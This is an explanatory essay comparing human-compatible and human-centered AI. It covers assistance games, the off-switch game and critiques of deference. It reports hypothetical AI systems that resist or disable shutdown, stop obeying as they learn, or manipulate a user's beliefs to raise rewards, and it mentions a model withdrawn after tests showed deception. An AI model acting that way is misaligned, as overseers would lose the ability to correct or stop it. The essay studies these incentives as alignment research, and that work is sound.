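# Human-compatible AI and human-centered AI: two programs for making AI beneficial

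## What the two programs propose

Human-compatible AI and human-centered AI are two research programs for making artificial intelligence good for people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the human-compatible program in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wants machines to pursue what people want while remaining unsure what that is, and to learn it from what people do. Human-centered AI grew out of the design of user interfaces. Its best-known theorist, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, helped build the field of human-computer interaction. He wants tools that extend people's abilities and leave them in charge. David Poole and Alan Mackworth treat the two programs as one question in the *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* section of their AI textbook, where they cite both men on how designers can create human-centred "or" human-compatible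 AI. However, a machine built on Russell's plan could respond differently to a button press than one built on Shneiderman's.

### Russell's objection to the standard model

AI researchers call anything that perceives and acts an *agent*, such as a robot, a program or a thermostat. An agent's *objective* is whatever its choices aim at, such as winning a game of chess or reaching the airport. Since the field's early decades, most researchers have judged a machine's intelligence by how likely its actions are to achieve its objectives. Russell calls the resulting way of building AI the *standard model*. People specify a fixed objective for the machine, and the machine works out how to achieve it.

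The theory behind this came from philosophy and economics. A person's *preferences* are how much she would want each possible outcome, and *utilities* are the numbers that express them. Suppose a traveler assigns a utility of 100 to catching her flight and 0 to missing it, and paying the taxi fare lowers her utility by 15. The train gets her there in time on 80 days out of 100, and the taxi on 98. The train's average utility is then 80 and the taxi's is 98 minus 15, or 83, so she should take the taxi. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces this rule of weighting each outcome by its probability to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions (for example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C) acts as though she were following this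 rule.

Suppose a machine makes the trip for her, and its designer gives it the objective "reach the airport as fast as possible" but leaves out the fare, her fear of speeding and the cyclists on the road. The machine will give those things no weight. Russell thinks that nobody can write a complete and correct objective for a machine acting in the real world. He compares the attempt to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and lost his food and his family to the wish. An incomplete objective hardly matters for a laboratory robot that can only roll around the building and obey orders such as "go to the elevator", because it has few ways to surprise anyone, but the danger grows as machines become able to do more.

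His favorite present-day example is social media. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he argues that algorithms set to maximize clicks will learn to change their users so that their clicks are more predictable, because this also increases clicks. He cites a magazine article he co-wrote, so the example is better taken as an account of how a wrong objective could do harm than as a measurement of harm done.

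In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell disputes some researchers' claim that people can always switch off a misbehaving machine. He argues that a sufficiently capable machine will have taken steps to prevent this, since it cannot achieve its objective while it is off. It needs no survival instinct to do so, only an objective and enough foresight. In a passage that the religious technology group AI and Faith quotes in its review of his book, Russell grants that the standard model works if the objective is sure to be complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. He expects both conditions to fail as AI becomes more powerful.

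### The three principles

Russell traces the error to a definition of intelligence that fits people and that researchers carried over to machines. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives. Machines, he argues, are not, and ought to pursue ours. *Human Compatible* turns this into three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
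3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

The principle about the objective leaves the machine with no interests of its own. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics included a rule that a robot must protect its own existence. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell calls such a rule unnecessary. If people would rather not lose an expensive robot, a machine that serves their preferences already has a reason to protect itself, for example by staying out of a river.

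Uncertainty is the more unusual ingredient. Suppose a host serving tea doesn't know whether his guest takes sugar, and puts the probability at 0.5. That probability is his *belief*. The guest then glances at the sugar bowl. People who take sugar glance at it eight times in ten, and people who don't take it glance at it two times in ten. The host should *update* his belief by comparing the probability that the guest takes sugar and glances (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4) with the probability that the guest doesn't take sugar and glances (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The first is four fifths of the total, so his belief rises to 0.8. This is Bayes' rule, and Russell's machine would apply it to people's preferences in general.

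Russell concedes that being unsure about preferences does not always make a machine safer. If the host could never learn more about what the guest wants, he would do best to average over the possibilities and act on the average, as a machine with a fixed objective does. Uncertainty makes a difference when more evidence is available. Suppose that tea made as the guest likes it is worth 10, tea made the wrong way is worth 0, and the bother of a question subtracts 1. After the glance, adding sugar is worth 8 and asking is worth 9, so the host should ask. If he had fixed on "guests want sugar" as his objective, he would have seen no reason to ask. For Russell, the main difference between his model and the standard one is that people keep giving machines information about their preferences while the machines are running.

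Russell has lately taken care to distinguish this from the idea of a machine that knows exactly what people want. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed deception and other misalignment. Russell discussed the decision with that outlet. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, says he regrets the word "alignment", which he began using in 2014. People take it to mean perfecting the machine's goals once and then leaving it to run. He considers perfect alignment unattainable.

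The behavior that Russell treats as evidence of what people want includes choices, inaction, requests, permissions and commands, and even the objects and institutions that people have made. The machine has to interpret all of it. Someone who loses a game of chess has made a mistake somewhere, but a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she preferred to lose. The machine therefore needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's actions depend on what she wants, and much of the program's difficulty lies in that assumption. Russell's group has formalized the scheme mathematically as the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows at the start.

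### Shneiderman's tools

In the book *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) describes technologies that "augment, amplify, empower, and enhance humans rather than replace them" and that keep people in control. One of his standard examples, from an earlier paper with the same main title (Shneiderman, 2020), is the mobile phone camera. The screen previews the picture, and software automatically sets the aperture, finds the focus and compensates for a shaking hand. The user decides what to photograph and when, and can tap a friend's face to correct the focus if the camera has focused on a bush in front of the friend.

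Shneiderman distinguishes between *automating* a task, where a machine does it in a person's place, and *augmenting* a person, who can then do more herself. In a 2021 essay he applied this distinction to clearing an older person's dinner table. Conventional AI might lead to a robot that carries the plates to the kitchen and brings them back on request, which he sees as eroding the person's agency. He would put a small dishwasher in or beside the table so that she can load the plates herself. The dishwasher still automates the washing, but she clears the table, starts the machine and knows where her plates are. The example is less persuasive for someone who can no longer lift a plate. For people with disabilities, Shneiderman's answer relies partly on help from other people. A volunteer who delivers a meal may also clear the table, and software can plan the volunteer's route.

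Shneiderman objects to design advice that treats automation and augmentation as a trade-off, since one device can provide both. Google's guidebook for AI designers, for instance, presented them as alternatives to weigh against each other. He measures automation and human control separately and thinks a good design can often have plenty of both.

He thinks control comes from the interface. Users should be able to understand the machine, predict it and change what it is doing. His model is *direct manipulation*, in which people act on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and see the result at once, as when someone drags a file to an on-screen trash can. People are responsible for what happens when they use a machine, so they must be able to anticipate what it will do. He therefore rejects talk of computers as teammates or partners and prefers the word "supertools".

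His evidence is mostly devices that work: cameras, thermostats, elevators, and ovens. He acknowledges that he chose them as good examples. He also says that the field still lacks objective measures of control and autonomy, so whether a given design scores high on both is partly a matter of judgment.

Shneiderman speaks for one strand of a broad movement. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) calls human-centered AI an umbrella term and collects definitions that have little in common beyond a concern for people. Under one, designers need only remember that an algorithm belongs to a larger system that includes humans, while another requires attention to users, communities and society. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) found 78 attributes of "human-centeredness" in the definitions it reviewed. When *Visualization for Human-Centered AI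 Tools* (2024) proposed a definition built on Shneiderman's four verbs, an AI ethicist its researchers consulted objected that the definition captured only the "tooling" part, and that the reason for building a system also mattered.

Even the word "tool" is disputed. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, another leading voice in the movement, uses it much as Shneiderman does. Her remark that tools have no values apart from human ones gave Afifi-Sabet (2026) his headline, *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values*. But Xu (2026), in the handbook chapter *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, thinks AI systems are becoming possible collaborators as well as tools, and accepts this so long as people keep the leading role and the final say.

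### An agent or a tool

Neither Russell nor Shneiderman sees any merit in machine autonomy for its own sake. Russell holds that AI has no value beyond its benefit to humanity, and Shneiderman doubts that pilots, doctors or shoppers have any interest in autonomous computers. Both worry that people will lose abilities they hand over to machines. Both also draw on aviation for safeguards. Russell wants governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft, and Shneiderman wants independent oversight and the equivalent of a flight recorder in every robot.

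Social media recommendations trouble both Russell and Shneiderman, but they diagnose the problem differently. Russell blames the fixed objective of maximizing clicks. Shneiderman, in his 2020 paper, worries about malicious actors who exploit the system, and suggests giving users more control over what it shows them. This reflects a difference in method. Russell begins his history of rational action with Aristotle and wants machines that are provably beneficial. In his 2021 essay, Shneiderman names Aristotle as the forefather of a rationalism that he thinks has too much influence on AI, and sides with Leonardo da Vinci, who learned how fluids move by watching birds and water. Shneiderman likewise prefers to study AI systems by watching people use them.

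The two programs differ on what the machine is. Russell's machine is an agent that acts for a person. In AI, an agent need not act on anyone's behalf, but Russell's principles add that requirement. He compares the relationship to that of an employer and an employee, except that the machine has no interests of its own. Shneiderman's machine is a tool that a person operates. He was already arguing against software agents in 1997, in public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, whose agents would take the initiative based on their knowledge of users' interests. Russell's proposal does not quite fit either side of that debate, because his machine may take the initiative but does not assume that it knows the user's interests.

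In Shneiderman's account of an elevator, a passenger presses a button, the button lights up to confirm that the elevator has registered her intent, and the elevator goes to that floor. The press is a command. Russell lists commands among the kinds of behavior that carry information about preferences, so in his view the press is also evidence of what the passenger wants. Usually the evidence is so strong that an elevator built on either plan would do the same thing. But suppose a clinic has moved from the fifth floor to the sixth, and most people who press 5 this week come back a minute later and press 6. An elevator on Shneiderman's plan would still go to the fifth floor, perhaps with a notice about the move beside the buttons. An elevator on Russell's plan might ask whether the passenger wants the clinic or, if the evidence were strong enough, go straight to the sixth. Going straight to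 the sixth would save most passengers a trip, but it would carry anyone who wanted the fifth floor past it.

A machine can treat a button press as a command and still refuse some presses. Shneiderman approves of elevator doors that will not open between floors and self-cleaning ovens that stay locked above 600 degrees Fahrenheit. Designers set the same limits for every user in advance, so people can learn them. A limit that depends on what the machine infers about a particular person is harder to predict, though it can catch mistakes that no designer foresaw. How often the machine would catch such mistakes, and how often it would overrule someone who meant what they pressed, depends on its model of the human.

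## The paperclip game and learning what a person wants

Russell's principles leave open how a machine should infer what people want from what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, gave the first formal version of his proposal. The title refers to an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. In *inverse* reinforcement learning, it watches someone act and works out which rewards would explain the behavior.

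The older technique has two flaws as a way to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they go to some trouble for coffee, but it should want the person to have coffee, not want coffee for itself. Second, the technique assumes that the person acts efficiently, as though no robot were there. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee in silence teaches the robot little. It would learn more if she explained the steps and showed it where she keeps the spare coffee, and if it asked what the button with the steam symbol does.

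### A game with one shared goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe a game in which a human and a robot are on the same side. Its parts are:

- a set of *states*, the ways the world can be at a given moment;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a *reward parameter*, written θ (theta), which represents the human's preferences and which only she can see;
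- a reward function, which turns the state, the two actions and θ into a number that both players receive;
- a *prior*, the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Each has a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions given what has happened so far. A solution is a pair of policies that earns the highest total reward on average. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the robot has to learn about θ from what the human does. The human will teach and the robot will learn whenever doing so raises their shared reward, without being told to.

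The hidden goal comes from earlier work. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a person who picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open, and an assistant that sees her actions but not her goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. Fern and colleagues had published a first version in 2007, and *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, by Fern and Tadepalli, named the model the hidden-goal Markov decision process. When people tried the assistant in two game-like programs, it saved them substantial work.

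In that model, the person is part of the environment. She follows a fixed policy, possibly a poor one, and the assistant plans around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player in a game, so she can act differently because a robot is learning from her.

### Paperclips and staples

Their example is an office that needs supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.8, she values a paperclip four times as much as a staple. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

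When the robot moves, it will get no more evidence, so it should act on m, the average value of θ in its belief. Then 90 paperclips are worth 90m and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m). A paperclip and a staple are together worth 1, so 50 of each are worth 50 whatever m is. The mixed batch is therefore best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose the human ignores the robot and makes whatever is worth most to her at once. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above, and she has a reason to make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot knows her rule and sees two staples, it can conclude that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

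But the human can anticipate this. Each of her choices leads to a different batch from the robot:

| The human makes | The robot makes | Total value to her | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It is better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). Between those values, she should make one of each. At θ = 0.49, she slightly prefers two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, to the mixed pair, which is worth 1. But if she makes the mixed pair, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

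The robot can expect her to do this, so if she makes one of each, it can infer that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The average is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each, and neither player could gain by changing policy alone.

So the human does best by teaching, even if she does her own part of the task slightly worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to behave this way, and that a robot built to assume people perform the task expertly may misread them. The benefit is modest in the office example. If all values of θ are equally likely, teaching helps about 11 percent of people, who gain an average of 2.5 on a total of about 50.

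The human in this game also cannot tell the robot what to make. On Shneiderman's plan, the robot might have three buttons, one for each batch. At θ = 0.49 she would make two staples, press the button for 50 of each and end up with 51.02, slightly more than she gets by teaching. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that the person in their version of the game cannot tell the robot which meal she wants. They do so to imitate people's difficulty in specifying their wishes. Learning from behavior is more useful when there are too many options to put on buttons, or when the person could not say which one she wanted.

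### What the robot has to remember

What the robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole policy for choosing actions. Suppose the human made one of each whenever θ was between 1/3 and 2/3. If the human made two staples, the robot could then infer that θ was below 1/3, and it should act as though θ were 1/6, not 1/4. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which applies the model to a robot that helps build shapes from blocks, calls this dependence on the whole policy a distinctive feature of assistance games.

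Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game always has a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it reached that belief. Both players see every state and action, and only the human knows θ, so the past matters to the robot only for what it revealed about θ. The human has seen the same evidence and can work out what the robot believes. The game therefore reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker, whereas in most team problems with private information, each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen, and the computation quickly becomes intractable.

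That problem is still hard, because the decision-maker has to choose a complete rule for the human, with an action for every value of θ she might have. In a kitchen with four possible actions and ten possible recipes, there are 4 to the power of 10 such rules, or about a million. Malik and colleagues avoided trying every rule by using the fact that the human knows θ, which lets a computer directly calculate her best reply to any plan the robot might follow. In their cooking game, a sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, while tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. A cook who wants soup can therefore show it by starting with tomatoes instead of meat, which both recipes use. In their solutions, the human taught the robot in this way, although nobody had programmed her to do so. The games were still small, and tasks as large as building a house in Minecraft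 required further work.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation where a robot moved around a grid and some places were better than others. The landscape had 3 or 10 features, and θ determined how good or bad each one was. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game. The robot then started again from a random place and steered itself. The researchers drew 500 values of θ and tried two kinds of demonstration on each. In the "expert" demonstration, the human went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that place was. In the "instructive" demonstration, she gave up some reward to follow a path that better represented her preferences as a whole. In the illustrated example, she visited both good areas on the map.

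After instructive demonstrations, the robot earned closer to what it could have earned if it had known θ. It also did better on two other measures of learning. The differences were large, but the human was simulated by an algorithm designed around the way the robot learned. Most users know far less about the machines they teach.

A follow-up varied how well the robot expected the human to choose. The robot did best when it expected her to choose well most of the time but not always. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from her choices, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that lead to the same perfect path.

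### When people choose badly

The solutions in the 2016 paper assume a perfectly rational human, an assumption that Malik and colleagues relaxed. Their method needs only a formula for how likely she is to take each action, given how much each is worth to her. The usual formula, called *Boltzmann rationality*, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best action. In the office game with θ = 0.49 and β = 0.5, she would make one paperclip and one staple about 85 percent of the time, two staples 11 percent of the time and two paperclips 4 percent of the time.

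However, this formula treats mistakes as random slips, and people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a *reward function*, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which is how she gets from what she wants to what she does. The robot sees only what she does. If she makes two staples, she may prefer staples and choose well, prefer paperclips and reliably choose the worst option, or have no preference and make staples regardless. Watching her for longer or in other situations will not settle which is true, because some planner can always make the wrong reward function fit everything she does.

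Choosing the simplest explanation probably would not lead the robot to what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The idea that a person always does the opposite of what she wants is odd, but by this measure it is hardly more complicated than the original explanation, because it only puts a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner. Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the sensible one. For example, the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does requires no account of her mistakes, while a sensible explanation has to cover details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about minus signs for any reasonable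 programming language, but it remains a conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones.

They do not conclude that machines can never learn what people want. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Designers would have to give a machine similar assumptions, and researchers have tried several. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant that gives advice treats both a person's rewards and biases as unknown, though it still needs a model of how each bias would affect the person's choices.

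Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that the machine assume people make sensible use of limited time and memory. Someone who acts out of habit, for example, saves herself the effort of planning. On this assumption, the machine can discount a hasty mistake and give more weight to decisions that a person thought about for longer. The assumption also makes the reversed explanation implausible, since always choosing the worst option is not a sensible use of time or memory. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. Either way, the machine's model of the human has to contain assumptions that it cannot learn from watching people, however long it watches. If those assumptions are wrong, the machine may become confident about the wrong θ.

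### When preferences change

In the 2016 game, θ never changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell (2024), examine what happens when preferences change and the machine can change them. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Treating her words as commands doesn't help, because her first command was to refuse the second. Treating them as evidence of what she wants doesn't help much either, because she may have meant what she said both times.

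Carroll and colleagues' other main example involves influence. An assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would now rate seeing them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who would rate each further dose at +100. If the assistant adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him the theories scores higher by the third round, so it makes him a conspiracy theorist. They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar incentive, which puts Russell's complaint about social media in mathematical form.

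An assistant that sticks to a person's original preferences can go wrong too. If Bob already believed the theories when he got the assistant, it would keep him believing them even if he began to have doubts. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one.

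Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. Each rule either rewards influence the person may not want or makes the machine too cautious to be much use. One of the most careful rules allows only behavior the person would like at least as much as inaction, under every preference they might end up with. In Bob's case, that leaves only inaction. Because the examples are small and invented, they show that each rule can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

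*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a related objection to the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. Those judgments are collected at one point in time, and the chatbot keeps acting on them while its users and the world change. A robot in an assistance game keeps learning while it runs, but θ stays the same throughout the game.

### Whose preferences, and whether they fit on one scale

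Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, raised a different worry in the magazine. He argued that people will never agree on one conception of the good life, so it is unclear which values AI should serve. Gardels then published Russell's reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell said that nobody he knew in the field expected to put a single universal set of values into a machine. He considers "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid, for the same reasons he rejects fixed objectives. He wants machines to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer". That could mean billions of separate models, which he thinks is feasible because Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles.

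Russell accepts that conflicting preferences require trade-offs, but he points out that this is true whoever makes the decision. A simple system could add up everyone's utilities. A decision that affected only Americans would then reflect American preferences, and one that affected only Chinese people would reflect theirs. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Russell wants to impose his own values. But adding up utilities assumes that each person's preferences fit on a single scale, and that the scale is the same for everyone.

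Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that even one person's preferences always fit this model. They give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If she did find them equally good, a small pay rise in one country would make her prefer it, but it may well not. No value of θ can represent preferences like hers. If a person makes one paperclip and one staple because she cannot compare them, the robot cannot tell her apart from someone who values them equally.

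Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, directs the same objection at assistance games. He grants that they are an improvement, because they can lead a machine to accept correction when it would otherwise pursue a fixed target. But the machine is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, not about whether she has one. Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. The objection is weaker if such values are merely hard to compare.

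One remedy is to give the machine a richer model of preferences, such as a range of utilities instead of a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it could then recognize a hard choice and point it out to the person. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still pick something when it acts, and that it can't ask about every decision. This is a serious problem for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, but less so for a choice as rare as emigration.

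Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences as the target. They want each AI system to meet standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, with the standards negotiated by the people affected. They still accept a single scale for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. Paperclips, staples and the pizza that Russell says he wants machines to get right all belong in that category, but the choice of which life to lead doesn't.

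## The off-switch game and letting a person stop the machine

A robot that has learned the wrong preferences will act on them unless someone can stop it. But a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep people away from its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether a robot that is unsure what a person wants would have a reason to leave the switch alone. They used a small assistance game in which the robot makes a single decision.

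### Acting, switching off or deferring

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, announcing the action and letting her allow or stop it.

| The robot | If she would allow the action | If she would stop it |
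|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Defers | U | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the human is rational, so she stops the action exactly when U is below 0. Deferring then gives the robot all the good outcomes of acting and replaces the bad ones with 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ (delta) for the robot's incentive to defer, which is how much better deferring is than the best alternative. It is the smaller of two amounts:

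- the gain over switching off, which is the probability that U is positive times its average value when positive;
- the gain over acting, which is the probability that U is negative times the average loss when negative.

Neither amount can be below zero, so the robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, it does strictly better. This result, called the off-switch theorem, holds even for a robot that is 99 percent sure its action is good, though the gain may be tiny.

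Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The robot benefits because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whether the action was good or bad, the robot would learn nothing from a strike and would have no reason to leave the switch exposed.

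### A hotel booking

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a traveler. By the robot's estimate, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to +60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot defers to her, there is a 0.6 chance that she wants the hotel, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she stops it, and the value is 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes from preventing bad bookings, which have a probability of 0.4 and an average value of −20.

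But people make mistakes. Suppose the traveler chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 30 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 18 − 26e.

Booking at once is still worth 10, so the robot should stop deferring once e exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. Above that error rate, booking is the better choice even if she says no. If e is 0.4 and she rejects the hotel, it is equally likely to be good or bad for her. A good hotel is worth 30 on average and a bad one −20, so the robot should still book. At e = 0.5 her answer is no more reliable than a coin flip, and deferring is worth only 5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general formula, which works for any belief about U and allows different error rates for good and bad actions.

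A fixed error rate is a crude assumption, because people are less likely to misjudge a choice when a lot depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used the Boltzmann formula, which makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. With β = 0.1, the traveler would reject a hotel worth 10 to her 27 percent of the time, but one worth 40 only 2 percent of the time. She would be wrong about 14 percent of the time overall, and deferring would be worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 under a fixed error rate of 14 percent.

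The theorem also assumes that asking has no downside, but questions interrupt people, which is a serious problem in office software. If asking reduces the payoff by c, deferring to a traveler who never errs is worth 18 − c, so asking is worthwhile only if c is below 8. If she errs one time in ten, c must be below 5.4.

### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school, and the toddler pressing the switch would be poor evidence that it was failing to do so. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the passenger's judgment.

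The theorem therefore gives people control on one condition, that the machine has a good enough opinion of their judgment. A switch that cuts the car's power has no such condition. It treats the press as a command, and it works whoever presses it and whatever the software has concluded about them. The toddler could use it to stop the car in traffic, so designers would have to decide in advance who can reach it. On the other hand, it would also work for a competent adult whom the car had misjudged. (A stop control can still fail its users for other reasons, as one did on the Boeing 737 MAX.)

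### Deference fades as the robot learns

A robot in an assistance game is supposed to become less uncertain over time. Suppose that what the robot learns about the traveler narrows the range of possible values but leaves the average at 10:

| Possible values of the booking | Booking at once | Deferring, if she never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying | Highest worthwhile cost of asking |
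|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% | 8 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% | 1.25 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

By the last row, the robot is sure that the hotel is not a bad choice, so it will book without asking if asking has any downside or chance of error. Optimism has a similar effect. Neth considers a robot that puts the value of booking between −10 and 90. Booking has an expected value of 40 and deferring 40.5, so an error rate of about 1.2 percent is enough to make the robot stop deferring.

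Russell's group accepts that a robot will obey less as it learns what a person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then decides whether to obey. In the simulations, the robot obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The paper also proves that if its model is right, the robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders.

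Critics think the loss of deference defeats the purpose of an off switch. The best-known version of this objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, responding to Russell's center at Berkeley. In Arbital's example, an AI is unsure which of three goals is right and sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It could conclude that it has been pursuing the wrong goal and let them shut it down. It could also avoid shutdown, study people until it has nothing more to learn, and then pursue whichever goal the evidence favors. If it expects the second option to work out better, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

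The 2016 game leaves out this option because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide. In the hotel example, suppose the robot could find out exactly what the booking is worth by reading the traveler's old hotel reviews. Reading them and then deciding for itself would be worth 18, while deferring to her would be worth 18 − 26e, so the robot would prefer the reviews if she ever made mistakes.

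Designers could try to make the robot believe that it cannot learn the right goal by watching people. Arbital argues that this would remove the robot's reason to defer, since it defers only because it thinks people's actions depend on the right goal. Designers could also program the robot to stay more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that it strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

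A defender of Russell's approach can reply that a robot no longer needs an off switch once it has correctly learned what people want. Arbital largely agrees that if anyone knew how to build a machine that would reliably learn the right values, they could let it run. The disagreement is about whether anyone can build one. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* imagines a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only which color that is. If people ran for the off switch, the machine might conclude at most that it had picked the wrong color.

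### When the robot's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by leaving out of the robot's model some of the features that determined what the simulated person wanted. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose a robot models a traveler's hotel preferences by price alone, as a preference for either lower or higher prices. It will always book the cheapest hotel or the most expensive. If the traveler tells it to book a mid-priced hotel because it is near the station, no preference in the robot's model can explain the order, so the robot will not follow it.

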